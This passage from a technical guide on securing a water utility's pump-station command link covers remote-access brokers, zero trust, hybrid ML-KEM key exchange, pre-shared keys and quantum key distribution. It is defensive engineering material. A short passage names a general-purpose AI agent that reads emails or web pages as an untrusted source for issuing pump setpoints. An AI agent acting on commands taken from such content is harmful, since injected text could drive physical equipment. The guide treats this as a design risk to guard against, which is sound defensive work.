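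The utility can easily check whether it has the same problem. Staff switch off the ordinary link to one station and check that setpoints still arrive, then switch off the command link and check that the pumps return to their old schedule. Two links with different names may depend on the same mast, power supply or login server.

### Who starts the connection, and who may join it

The NCSC's rule that connections should start from inside the control network doesn't settle which end should open the tunnel, because both ends belong to the utility. If the treatment works connects to the stations, each of the 12 roadside cabinets needs a port listening on the phone company's network. If the stations connect to the treatment works, only one device has to listen, and staff can patch it without travelling. The stations should therefore start the connections, and the central gateway should accept them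 only from those 12.

Whichever end opens the tunnel, the model's server starts each command once it is up. A firewall between the server and the central gateway can let the server connect outwards and block anything in the other direction, so an intruder who captures the gateway still has to find a way back to the model. But the intruder could send setpoints to the stations without reaching the model.

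The command tunnel carries setpoints from one computer to 12 others, and nobody should be able to log in through it. Engineers who reprogram controllers or change the gateways' settings need a separate route. The invented utility has cut remote support, so its staff do this work on site. A utility that keeps remote support needs a broker for these connections.

CISA calls the broker a jump host and strongly recommends one for old control networks, because it adds a proper login in front of controllers that have none. It can also record what the engineer does. In its 2026 guidance, the NCSC prefers one well-maintained broker for all vendors to a separate VPN for each. In a 2019 paper, it recommended separate, isolated access systems for different suppliers, which limits what an intruder at one supplier can reach. A small utility could reasonably run one broker and let each vendor reach only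 its own equipment.

Opening the broker only for specific jobs removes most of the exposure. If the vendor needs two hours a month, the route is open for 24 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 0.3 per cent. Leaving it open throughout office hours is a poor substitute. At the large Polish plant, the intruders' earlier activity took place mostly during the working day, so a nine-to-five route would have been open during most of that activity. CISA warns that staff may set up unofficial connections if approvals are slow, and it considers emergency access essential. The NCSC wants any use of an emergency account to trigger the highest level of alarm.

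Anyone who logs in from outside should need a password and a second proof of identity that resists phishing. A six-digit code from a phone doesn't resist phishing, because a person can type it into a fake login page and the attacker can use it immediately. A hardware security key answers a challenge tied to the address of the real page, so a fake page gets nothing useful. Requiring a key would probably have kept out anyone who had only a stolen password in Ukraine, at Colonial or in Poland. It would not have stopped the attackers who exploited Cisco's software, and some of the Polish gateways also had a past record of serious flaws.

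### Browsing down

A login check on the broker gives little assurance that the engineer's computer is secure. Malware on the engineer's laptop can wait until the engineer has logged in with a security key, then send its own instructions through the open session. The NCSC's 2019 paper calls it a misconception that an intermediate machine can create trust in an untrustworthy device.

The NCSC's alternative is to "browse down", which means that the machine giving instructions should be at least as trustworthy as the machine receiving them. Any device that opens outside email or browses the web counts as untrusted. An engineer who wants to do both jobs on one laptop should keep the risky activity inside a separate virtual computer, so that an infection there has no control over the trusted system beneath it. The engineer should not read email on the main system and open a window into the plant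 from there.

The utility already has one laptop reserved for controller work. The NSA recommends at least two dedicated administration machines, in case one fails, connected only to the management network. The utility can go further with the gateways and allow changes only through a cable plugged in on site, which the NCSC suggests for critical security controls.

The NCSC's paper treats operating physical equipment as broadly similar to administering a computer system. A model that issues setpoints is therefore in the same position as an engineer, and its server should also be at least as trustworthy as the pump controllers. A scheduler that reads tank levels and 48 checked numbers can meet that standard, but a general-purpose AI agent that reads supplier emails or web pages cannot, even with a well-secured tunnel to the pumps. The agent takes in the same kind of material that makes an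 engineer's laptop untrusted.

### The zero-trust objection

Some security specialists would say that the plan relies too much on where a message comes from. Under the approach called zero trust, a system does not trust a user or device just because it is on a particular network. The system checks the identity and circumstances behind each request, and its designers assume an intruder is already inside.

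By contrast, a conventional VPN checks users once and then treats them as insiders. In the NCSC's example, a vendor who connects by VPN to a control network with no internal divisions can reach every device on it, not just the vendor's own. In Poland, the intruders got past the VPN and found equipment that accepted factory passwords, presumably because the owners thought only trusted people would get that far. In its April 2026 guide, CISA tells operators not to buy components that rely on an air gap or network divisions alone, because these give a false sense of isolation.

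The guide also calls a blanket transfer of zero trust from office computing to control systems "neither reasonable nor feasible". Many controllers are decades old, cannot identify users, and carry out any correctly formatted command. If every command had to wait for approval from a login server, a fault in that server could cut off the water supply.

For such equipment, CISA describes network separation as one of the most effective controls and recommends building on it. Separation limits what an intruder with a stolen password can reach. If an intruder gets in through a forgotten connection, identity checks limit what they can do. CISA also suggests controlling access to individual data points within a controller. The utility could use this to restrict the model's server to its 12 setpoints, even though the server is on the right network and uses a valid key for its commands.

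Combining network separation with an identity check gives less protection if one device does both jobs. An old pump controller cannot check permissions, so the station's gateway has to terminate the tunnel and check which commands are allowed. An attacker who takes over the gateway gets past both, and protection then has to come from limits inside the controller or from a device wired to the pump that accepts no input from the gateway.

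## Protecting the link with post-quantum cryptography

The gateways on the tunnel to the pumping stations use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to agree on a shared secret and digital signatures to prove their identities. Homeland Security Newswire's *Anthropic’s Infeasible Attack Is No Reason to Delay Quantum-Resistant Encryption* recounts that in the 1990s the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large and accurate enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that protect both. Engineers usually build these tools from elliptic curves or from RSA, an older method, and Shor's technique works on all of them.

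The rest of the tunnel is much less vulnerable to quantum attacks. Once the gateways share session keys, they protect each packet with symmetric cryptography, in which both sides use the same secret key. Slides by Stern (2026) show that the NSA's quantum-resistant suite, CNSA 2.0, still includes AES-256, an encryption method that many VPNs already use. The utility therefore has to strengthen only the key exchange and the proof of identity.

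### Recorded traffic and forged commands

An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a suitable quantum computer exists. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA believes that adversaries are already doing it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. To forge commands, however, an attacker needs the quantum computer while the controllers still trust the key, because a forged command cannot change what a pump has already done.

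| What the attacker goes after | When the machine must exist | Time for the calculation | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded setpoints | Any later date | Unlimited | Old pump speeds |
| A recorded support session | Any later date | Unlimited | Passwords or drawings that may still be current |
| The keys of a running tunnel | During the session | About an hour, if the gateways run a fresh exchange every hour | Forged commands until the keys change |
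| A gateway's signature key | Before the certificate expires | Months or years | The ability to pose as that gateway |
| The manufacturer's key for signing gateway software | While any device still trusts it | Possibly decades | The attacker's own software on every gateway of that model |

Authentication matters more than confidentiality on a command link. The command tunnel carries only setpoints, so a recording of it is of little use to an attacker. Its signature keys are far more useful, and they also give an attacker with a slow quantum computer the most time to work. An attacker who took six months to work out the treatment works' private key could then issue setpoints from inside the phone company's network to any station that connected.

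Website operators have mostly done the opposite, adopting post-quantum encryption before post-quantum authentication. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of browser connections to Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, use post-quantum encryption but still rely on classical certificates to prove identity. That order makes sense for medical records or private messages, which stay sensitive for decades. Google has since prioritised authentication over protecting recorded traffic, which Cloudflare interprets as concern that a code-breaking quantum computer could arrive as soon as 2030.

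### How soon the old methods could fail

In April 2026 Cloudflare described an estimate by the company Oratomic that about 10,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, would be enough to break P-256, a very common elliptic curve. Oratomic withheld some crucial details. Today's largest machines have a few thousand error-prone qubits, according to Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (2026). The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a machine also has to keep its errors low for the whole calculation.

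Whoever has the first quantum computer that can break today's public-key cryptography will probably use it against governments and banks rather than a small town's waterworks. Cloudflare cites an executive at IBM's quantum-security business who could not rule out attacks on high-value targets as early as 2029. The utility should fix factory passwords and forgotten modems before it worries about Shor's algorithm.

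Elliptic curves may weaken before then, even without a quantum computer. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, but they did not name the affected methods.

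Much of the circumstantial evidence points to P-256. The NSA dropped it from its recommendations in 2015, and Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that its browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, quotes NSA advice to turn on post-quantum settings or, failing that, use the strongest approved classical options.

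Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes a preprint from late October 2026 by researchers in Bochum. Their non-quantum algorithm attacks a b-bit elliptic curve in about 2 to the power of C × b/(log b)^¼ steps, where C is a constant they do not pin down. The best earlier general method needed about 2¹²⁸ steps for P-256. At b = 256, (log b)^¼ is only about 1.7, so the number of steps depends heavily on C, and nobody can yet say how many the new attack would need. In *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said that nothing indicated a practical break of P-256 today.

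The utility doesn't need to wait for the answer. It can move its gateways from P-256 to P-384, a larger curve that the NSA still accepts, and add a post-quantum method on top.

### How ML-KEM creates a shared secret

ML-KEM is the method the US standards institute NIST chose for agreeing on keys. Its security relies on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small deliberate errors. A simplified version for illustration keeps only the last two digits of every result.

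The station's gateway publishes the number 37. It picks a small secret, 2, and a small error, 1, and publishes 37 × 2 + 1 = 75. The treatment works wants to send a single bit, a 1, which it represents as 50. It picks its own small secret, 3, and sends two numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each. The first is 37 × 3 + 1 = 112, which becomes 12. The second is 75 × 3 + 1 + 50 = 276, which becomes 76. The gateway multiplies 12 by its secret and subtracts the result from 76, which leaves 52. The errors have not fully cancelled, but 52 is much closer to 50 than to 0, so the bit is 1.

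A secret of 2 is easy to guess, but the smallest real version has 512 secret numbers linked by hundreds of equations. The small errors in those equations stop the usual way of solving them from working.

Kampanakis (2026), in *Post-quantum Key Exchange with ML-KEM in the Internet Key Exchange Protocol*, describes the method's three operations and how to use them in IKEv2:

1. **KeyGen.** The station's gateway generates a public key and a private key, and sends the public key to the treatment works.
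2. **Encaps.** The treatment works uses the public key to produce a 32-byte shared secret and a ciphertext, which is a locked version of it. It sends back the ciphertext.
3. **Decaps.** The station unlocks the ciphertext with its private key and gets the same 32 bytes.

If someone has tampered with the ciphertext, Decaps produces an unrelated secret instead of reporting an error. The two ends then have different keys, and the tunnel fails to open. An attacker therefore can't learn about the private key by sending damaged ciphertexts and watching for error messages.

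Like Diffie–Hellman, ML-KEM does not prove who is at the other end, so the gateways still need the authentication step.

### Fitting ML-KEM into the tunnel

ML-KEM comes in three strengths, which NIST compares to the effort of breaking three versions of AES.

| Version | Station sends | Treatment works replies | Comparable to breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 800 bytes | 768 bytes | AES-128 |
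| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes | AES-192 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 bytes | 1,568 bytes | AES-256 |

Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, compare the 2,272 bytes of an ML-KEM-768 exchange with the 64 bytes of a modern elliptic-curve exchange. The extra data hardly matters to the utility, because with ML-KEM-1024 and a new exchange every hour, all 12 stations together would use about 0.9 megabytes a day.

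The size of a single message is a bigger problem. An internet packet usually holds at most 1,500 bytes, and some cellular links and tunnels allow less. An ML-KEM-1024 key does not fit in one. Routers can split an oversized packet, but firewalls often discard the pieces, and the tunnel then fails to open for no obvious reason. IKEv2 can avoid this by splitting messages itself, but only encrypted ones, so it cannot split the first message in each direction, which the gateways send before they have any keys.

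Kampanakis's solution is to run the classical exchange first:

1. The gateways exchange small Diffie–Hellman values, here on the curve P-384, and agree to use ML-KEM as well.
2. They use the resulting keys to encrypt the ML-KEM public key and ciphertext, which IKEv2 can now split into pieces that fit.
3. They mix the ML-KEM secret into the keys, and only then prove their identities and open the tunnel.

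In this hybrid exchange, an eavesdropper has to break both P-384 and ML-KEM to get the final keys. P-384 adds no protection against a quantum computer, but it protects the link if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM with ordinary computers. Kampanakis notes that researchers have proved this way of combining keys secure against eavesdroppers, but not against an attacker who interferes with the exchange.

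In July 2026 Kampanakis's draft was at the last stage before publication, with the RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards. Cloudflare already uses hybrid ML-KEM in its own IPsec service. A buyer should still ask the gateway's manufacturer which version of the specification it follows and test two gateways together before ordering 13, especially if they come from different suppliers.

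### Preventing a downgrade

Gateways that support both the hybrid and the classical exchange will normally choose the hybrid. Kampanakis warns that an attacker on the path between them may be able to force them back to the classical exchange, because each side of an IKEv2 negotiation authenticates messages in only one direction. The attacker would also have to control which messages got through and break the Diffie–Hellman exchange during the negotiation. That is much harder than decrypting recorded traffic with no time limit, and no one can do it today.

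The remedy has almost no drawbacks, though. At both ends of the tunnel, the operator turns off every option that lacks ML-KEM. A public website can't do this without losing visitors who have old browsers, but the utility owns all 13 gateways and knows what each supports. The risk is that a mistake in one setting could leave a station without a tunnel, and its pumps would run on their old schedule until someone fixed it.

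Staff can't upgrade every site at once. During the migration, the central gateway can withhold setpoints from each upgraded station until an ML-KEM exchange has taken place. Once the last station is upgraded, staff should remove the option to connect without ML-KEM everywhere. They should set a date for the removal, because temporary settings often stay in place for years.

### Proving identity without classical signatures

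Authentication is the command link's most important protection, but upgrading to ML-KEM alone would leave authentication vulnerable to quantum attack, because the gateways would still sign with elliptic curves or RSA. The quickest fix is a pre-shared key, an old technique.

An IKEv2 extension called RFC 8784 mixes such a key into the calculation of the session keys. The usual pre-shared-key login proves identity but adds nothing to the session keys. With the extension, an attacker who has broken both the Diffie–Hellman exchange and the gateway's signature still can't calculate the keys, and so can't seal a command that the station will accept. The extra key must be set as mandatory, because the extension otherwise lets gateways carry on without it if one end lacks it, which would let an attacker leave it out.

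RFC 8784 does not protect the initial connection, in which the gateways exchange their identities and settings. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9867 on Mixing Preshared Keys in the IKE_INTERMEDIATE and CREATE_CHILD_SA Exchanges* (2025) describes a newer standard that does. It also lets the gateways start using a fresh key without closing the tunnel, which helps when a source such as QKD equipment supplies new keys often. The utility could accept RFC 8784 on older gateways, since the list of its stations is hardly secret.

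Pre-shared keys are manageable for 12 stations, though they would be impractical for a company with 50,000 customers. Each station gets its own random 256-bit key, which is 64 hexadecimal characters if staff have to type it in. A device should generate the key, because an attacker could guess one like "Pumphouse7" without a quantum computer. Technicians can replace the keys on their quarterly round of the controllers. They should carry the keys on paper or a dedicated device and never send them through the tunnel the keys protect.

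Post-quantum signatures would remove this chore. NIST's main standard for them is ML-DSA, and the engineers who maintain IKEv2 have been drafting rules for using it there. In the strongest version, ML-DSA-87, a public key takes 2,592 bytes and a signature 4,627, so a gateway needs almost 12,000 bytes to send a certificate and a fresh signature. IKEv2 can split these because the gateways send them after encryption has started. Until the utility can buy gateways that support these signatures, P-384 certificates with a mandatory pre-shared key are a good substitute.

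Buyers need to consider the signature on the gateway's software earlier, at the time of purchase. The gateway checks each update against a public key that the manufacturer built in, sometimes in a chip that nobody can change. An attacker who can forge that signature can get the gateway to accept malicious software without breaking the tunnel's encryption. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes an NSA warning that failing to buy quantum-resistant protections could "require costly hardware replacement". The NSA's suite includes LMS and XMSS for software signatures, and both depend only on hash functions.

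### The lattice papers and the HAWK withdrawal

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on such problems, with results that an unreleased version of its Claude model had found. One paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind the two standards faster than any earlier method. The algorithm is faster only at sizes far larger than anyone uses, although several headlines reported that AI had cracked post-quantum encryption.

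ML-KEM arranges its secret numbers in blocks. KIberblick's *KI und Kryptografie* (2026) explains that the new attack becomes efficient when the blocks grow longer and their number stays the same. ML-KEM instead keeps every block at 256 numbers and uses more blocks in its stronger versions: two in ML-KEM-512, three in ML-KEM-768 and four in ML-KEM-1024. According to the cryptographer Chris Peikert, the computation the attack needs grows faster than exponentially with the number of blocks.

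The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would be far too few for the new attack to break the smallest version of ML-KEM, under assumptions that favoured the attacker. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are out of reach. Independent researchers told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that a machine able to run the new attack would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

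The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is less comfortable. ML-KEM-512 has only two blocks, so the attack is impractical mainly because of an enormous constant factor, and researchers have often shrunk such factors. The review group also expects improvements soon, though it doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break real keys. Peikert thinks that would take new ideas, because the attack inflates the lattice to a gigantic number of dimensions. Anthropic has less long-term confidence in this kind of lattice than before, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

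Aaronson's worry is a good reason to avoid ML-KEM-512 but a weak reason to delay the transition to post-quantum cryptography. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the review group recommended continuing the transition, because waiting would prolong reliance on methods that need far fewer quantum resources to break. The group advised choosing the highest security level an application can support. For 12 tunnels that each carry a few setpoints an hour, that is plainly ML-KEM-1024. Germany's information security agency, the BSI, had already left ML-KEM-512 off its recommended list in January.

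Government agencies kept to their plans. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the UK's NCSC judged the attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer". Two days after the papers appeared, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to CNSA 2.0. The agency had seen the lattice results but kept ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the suite's main algorithms.

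HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate in NIST's search for additional post-quantum signatures, fared worse. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped develop a better attack on HAWK, and the scheme's developers withdrew it the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. No production system had to change, because HAWK was still experimental. But if a manufacturer had already built HAWK permanently into a gateway, that hardware would have been obsolete a day after the report.

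A utility that distrusts this kind of lattice can use FrodoKEM, which lacks the block structure and is unaffected by the new attack. The BSI considers it the more conservative choice. Its messages are roughly ten times the size of ML-KEM's, which is a nuisance on a cellular link but not an obstacle for a tunnel that stays open for weeks. IKEv2 can run up to seven additional exchanges after the first, so the utility could add FrodoKEM later while keeping ML-KEM, if its gateways support it.

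### Migration dates and the life of the equipment

| Who set the date | Date | What should be finished |
|---|---|---|
| UK, NCSC | 2028 | A migration plan |
| UK, NCSC | 1 January 2031 | The highest-priority migration work |
| UK, NCSC | 2035 | The whole migration |
| US, federal agencies | End of 2030 | Post-quantum key exchange on the most important systems |
| US, federal agencies | End of 2031 | Post-quantum signatures on the same systems |
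| US, federal agencies | 2035 | Remaining systems, allowing for risk and available products |

The US dates come from a June 2026 memo by the Office of Management and Budget, as summarised by MeriTalk. They bind federal agencies, not town waterworks. They also set the deadline for key exchange a year before the one for signatures, which suits an agency protecting secrets but is the wrong order for a command link. Some companies are moving much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, and Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027.

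A utility can judge its deadline with a rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca. If the years that the data must stay protected plus the years that the migration will take exceed the years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists, the utility is already late. Engineering drawings that stay useful for 20 years fail this test on almost any forecast. Setpoints need protection for practically no time after they are sent, so the utility only has to finish migrating before the computer arrives. If it starts in 2027 and replaces four or five gateways a year, it finishes in 2029, with a year to spare on the forecast that seems to worry Google.

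Long equipment life makes the calculation less favorable. A pump controller that the utility installs in 2027 and keeps for 20 years will still be running in 2047, 12 years after the last date in the table. A gateway installed the same year with a ten-year life will last until 2037. The utility's equipment purchases in the next year or two are therefore migration decisions, even if it has no written plan. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* lists industrial control among the industries that are slow to adopt new standards.

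The old pump controller does no cryptography, so the utility can replace the separate gateway in front of it without reprogramming the pumps. A controller with a built-in VPN may be simpler to buy, but it ties a cryptographic method that may last five years to a machine that will last 20.

### Keeping the algorithms replaceable

Cryptographic agility is the ability to change algorithms without replacing the equipment. In IKEv2, each algorithm has a number, and gateways compare lists of these numbers when they connect. ML-KEM's three versions are 35, 36 and 37. Adding an algorithm means installing new software and editing the list, provided the device has enough memory and processing power to run it. The NSA asks buyers to check for that spare capacity, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

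Cryptographic agility, the ability to change algorithms quickly, can weaken security if staff leave every old method enabled for convenience, because an attacker can try to force the link to use one of them. The utility needs to be able to install a new algorithm quickly while permitting only a few at a time. A sensible list has one hybrid combination, with a tested replacement ready to enable.

### Configuration checklist for the 13 gateways

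1. **Record what each gateway uses now.** Note the key exchange, the certificate type, the software version and the method that protects software updates. Replace any P-256 certificate or key exchange first.
2. **Set up the hybrid exchange.** Use P-384 followed by ML-KEM-1024, and repeat both whenever the gateways replace their keys. Keep AES-256 for the packets.
3. **Add a pre-shared key for each station.** Make it random, 256 bits long and mandatory at both ends. Move to ML-DSA certificates when the gateways support them.
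4. **Test the packet size on every link.** Open the tunnel over the real cellular connection at each station, since a test on the office bench won't show which carriers discard large packets.
5. **Remove every classical-only option.** Then configure a spare gateway to offer only the old exchange and try to connect. The central gateway should refuse it and raise an alarm.
6. **Log the method that each tunnel actually negotiated.** A setting on a screen shows what the gateway should do. The log would show, for instance, that station 7 went back to P-384 alone after a software update.
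7. **Put replaceability in the purchase contract.** Ask for quantum-resistant signatures on software updates, spare memory, and a commitment to supply new algorithms for as long as the device is in service.
8. **Rehearse a change once a year.** Switch one station to a different permitted combination, time how long it takes, and switch it back. The time for one station, multiplied by 12 and with the driving added, is how long the utility would need after the next HAWK.

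## Using quantum key distribution on the link

Under the utility's plan for its gateways, a technician carries a fresh random key to each of the 12 pumping stations every quarter. Quantum key distribution (QKD) could generate such keys at both ends of an optical fibre, without the deliveries and without relying on a mathematical problem that a quantum computer could solve. A QKD system, which is probably close to what many buyers picture when they read "quantum-verified", verifies only whether anyone interfered with the photons that produced the key. It does not show who is at the far end of the fibre or what a command will do to a pump.

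### How BB84 makes a key

The best-known QKD protocol, BB84, dates from 1984. *Quantum cryptography* (Bennett and Brassard, 2020), a reissue of the original paper, describes encoding each bit in the polarisation of a single photon, the direction in which its light vibrates. The sender can use either of two bases. In the rectilinear basis, a horizontal photon means 0 and a vertical one means 1. In the diagonal basis, 45 degrees means 0 and 135 degrees means 1. A receiver who measures in the sender's basis gets the right bit, but measuring in the other basis gives a random bit and destroys the original. Nobody can avoid this by copying the photon first, because quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of an unknown state.

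Suppose the treatment works wants to share a key with one station:

1. The treatment works chooses a random bit and a random basis for each photon, and sends the photons down the fibre.
2. The station chooses its own random basis for each photon and records the result.
3. The two sides sift the results. Over an ordinary data link, the station announces the bases it used, and the treatment works replies with the positions that match. Neither reveals a bit. They discard the mismatches, about half of the photons that arrived.
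4. They estimate the error rate by revealing some of the remaining bits, perhaps a third, chosen at random. They then discard the revealed bits.
5. They correct errors. For each block of bits, they compare whether the number of 1s is odd or even. If the answers differ, they halve the block and compare again until they find the wrong bit.
6. They shorten the key to remove whatever an eavesdropper may have learned from the photons or from step 5. This is called privacy amplification.

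Here is how the first three steps might go for eight photons:

| Photon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit sent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Treatment works' basis | R | D | R | R | D | D | R | D |
| Station's basis | R | R | R | D | D | D | D | R |
| Station's result | 1 | random | 0 | random | 1 | 0 | random | random |
| Bit after sifting | 1 | – | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | – | – |

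A two-bit example shows how privacy amplification works. Suppose an attacker knows one bit of a pair. The two sides replace the pair with a single bit, 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. The attacker now knows nothing about the new bit, because the unknown bit could make it either 0 or 1. Real systems mix thousands of bits into a shorter string in a similar way.

### What the errors reveal

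The simplest attack is to intercept each photon, measure it and send on a replacement. The attacker has to guess the measurement basis. Half the guesses are right and cause no errors. After a wrong guess, the replacement photon is in the wrong basis, so the station gets a random result, which is wrong half the time. The attack therefore causes errors in ½ × ½ = 25 per cent of the sifted bits.

Each bit the two sides compare has a ¾ chance of agreeing despite the attack, so comparing n bits detects the attack with probability 1 − (¾)ⁿ, which is 94.4 per cent for 10 bits and 99.7 per cent for 20.

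Those figures assume perfect equipment and an attacker who intercepts everything, but real links have errors even without an attacker. Gkouliaras, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration of Quantum-Secure Communications in a Nuclear Reactor*, tested a commercial Toshiba system at Purdue University's research reactor and measured an error rate of about 4 per cent at 50 km. An attacker who intercepted one photon in ten would learn about 5 per cent of the sifted bits and add about 2.5 percentage points to the error rate, an increase that is hard to distinguish from the effect of a poor connector. A QKD system therefore attributes every error to an eavesdropper and shortens the key accordingly.

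The share of sifted bits that survives as secret key falls quickly as the error rate rises. In a simplified form of the formula that Gkouliaras and colleagues use, this share is 1 − 2h(E), where E is the error rate and h(E) = −E log₂E − (1 − E) log₂(1 − E). One h(E) is the share of bits given up to correct errors, and the other is the share given up to remove the eavesdropper's knowledge. At an error rate of 4 per cent about half of the bits survive, at 7.5 per cent less than a quarter, and at 11 per cent none. An attacker who intercepts every photon therefore gets no usable key, but also prevents the utility from getting one.

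### Who is at the other end of the fibre

The sifting messages travel over an ordinary data link, and Bennett and Brassard assume that an attacker can listen to this link but cannot alter its messages. Without that assumption, an attacker can cut both the fibre and the data link and put a QKD device between the two sites. The attacker runs BB84 with the treatment works while posing as the station, then runs it with the station while posing as the treatment works. Both error checks pass because nobody intercepted a photon in either session, and the attacker then shares a working key with each site.

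This would not be enough to forge a command at the invented utility, because its gateways also check each other's signatures. The utility uses hand-carried keys in case a quantum computer breaks those P-384 signatures. If it replaced the hand-carried keys with QKD keys from an unauthenticated link, an attacker with such a computer could pass the signature check and would already hold the QKD key.

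A better quantum protocol would not solve this problem. Renner and Wolf (2023), in *The debate over QKD*, explain that if the treatment works has no prior information about the real station, it cannot tell the station from an impostor. The two must either already share a secret or have a third party they both trust.

NCSC's *Quantum networking technologies*, a white paper from August 2025, describes the two practical remedies, which are to sign the ordinary messages with post-quantum signatures or to authenticate them with a pre-shared key. The NCSC considers pre-shared keys workable in some controlled environments but hard to manage at scale.

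Bennett and Brassard described a way to authenticate messages with a pre-shared key in 1984. The two sides use a short secret to compute a tag for each message, and someone without the secret has very little chance of producing a valid tag. Each tag uses up some of the secret, which the QKD system replaces with new key, so in principle a technician has to visit only once, to deliver the first secret. But a session that an attacker spoils uses up authentication key and produces none, so the station needs a reserve.

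### What QKD adds once the link is authenticated

Post-quantum signatures come from the same family of standards as ML-KEM, which can already be used to establish keys. A utility that trusts the signatures could reasonably question whether it also needs fibre for quantum key distribution.

Renner and Wolf answer that an attacker can get a QKD key only by defeating the authentication while the session is running. Someone who records everything and breaks the signatures ten years later learns nothing about the key. A recorded ML-KEM exchange lacks this protection, because anyone who eventually solves the underlying mathematical problem can recover the key.

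That advantage is small on a command link because recorded setpoints are of little use to anyone. It also covers only the key. Alotaibi, Fetais and Al-Kuwari (2026), in *Combining Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum Key Distribution*, point out that the systems they surveyed encrypt the data itself with ordinary ciphers such as AES, whose security still depends on computational difficulty. Only a one-time pad removes that dependence, and it uses one bit of key for every bit of message.

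If the utility already uses pre-shared keys, QKD removes the need to deliver more of them by hand, but this saves little work. Each station receives 96 setpoints a day. A separate 256-bit key for each would take 3,072 bytes a day, or about 280 kilobytes a quarter, which a technician can load in seconds on a scheduled visit. However, three months of keys would then sit in a roadside cabinet, whereas QKD makes keys shortly before use. An operator with hundreds of unstaffed sites might find it worth paying for QKD to avoid this.

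### Feeding the keys into an IPsec tunnel

The QKD equipment does not carry the commands. It supplies keys to the gateways, usually through ETSI GS QKD 014, a European standard for requesting them:

1. The QKD devices make keys continuously and store identical copies in a key server at each end, each key with an identifying number.
2. The treatment works' gateway requests a key from its local server and receives the key and its number.
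3. It sends only the number to the station's gateway, which uses it to fetch the same key from the server there.
4. Both gateways mix the key into the tunnel's session keys in the place that IKEv2 reserves for a pre-shared key.

Alotaibi and colleagues note that IKEv2 can combine a classical exchange, ML-KEM and a QKD key without non-standard cryptography. The standards do not yet specify how QKD key numbers map to those in IKEv2, or how often to refresh the keys, so gateways from different makers may handle these differently. The gateways also have to authenticate the key number, or an attacker could make the two ends use the wrong key.

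Each key crosses a short cable from the key server to the gateway. In one prototype that Alotaibi and colleagues describe, the servers were some distance from the machines that used the keys, and ordinary web encryption protected the connection between them. That design loses most of the security that the fibre link provided. At a pumping station, the key server and gateway belong in the same locked cabinet.

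As with the hand-carried keys, both ends must require the QKD key. An attacker who disturbs the fibre for long enough can then stop the gateways from getting keys and close the tunnel, but the pumps return to their old schedule.

### Distance, key rate and relay sites

Fibre absorbs light, typically about 0.2 decibels per kilometre. At that rate, one photon in ten survives 50 km, one in a hundred survives 100 km, and one in a thousand survives 150 km. Ordinary links make up for this loss with amplifiers, which copy the signal. Quantum key distribution can't use them because the photons' quantum states can't be copied accurately.

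In the Purdue measurements, the key rate also fell with distance, from about 315 kilobits a second at 50 km to zero at 145 km. Gkouliaras and colleagues imitated most of the distance with devices that dim the light, so the figures do not show how a cable under a road would behave. Some of the co-authors worked for Toshiba.

The range those rates allow depends on the encryption and the amount of data. The reactor's controller reports about 2,000 signals of 32 bits each. Sending them all once a second under a one-time pad uses 64 kilobits of key a second, which the system could supply up to about 85 km. With only the 68 most important signals, the limit was about 135 km. With AES and a new key every second, it was 140 km. These signals were readings sent out from the reactor, and nobody controlled the reactor over the link.

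A deployed link can be much slower. According to Alotaibi and colleagues, the IPsec trial by Alia and colleagues over 46 km of fibre produced 7.4 kilobits of key a second, while one tunnel carried 80 gigabits of data a second. Encrypting that data with a one-time pad would have needed roughly ten million times more key. The rate was ample for AES, because the gateways changed keys every 120 seconds and the link produced enough for more than 3,000 keys in that time. A pump scheduler would stay well within the key supply using either method.

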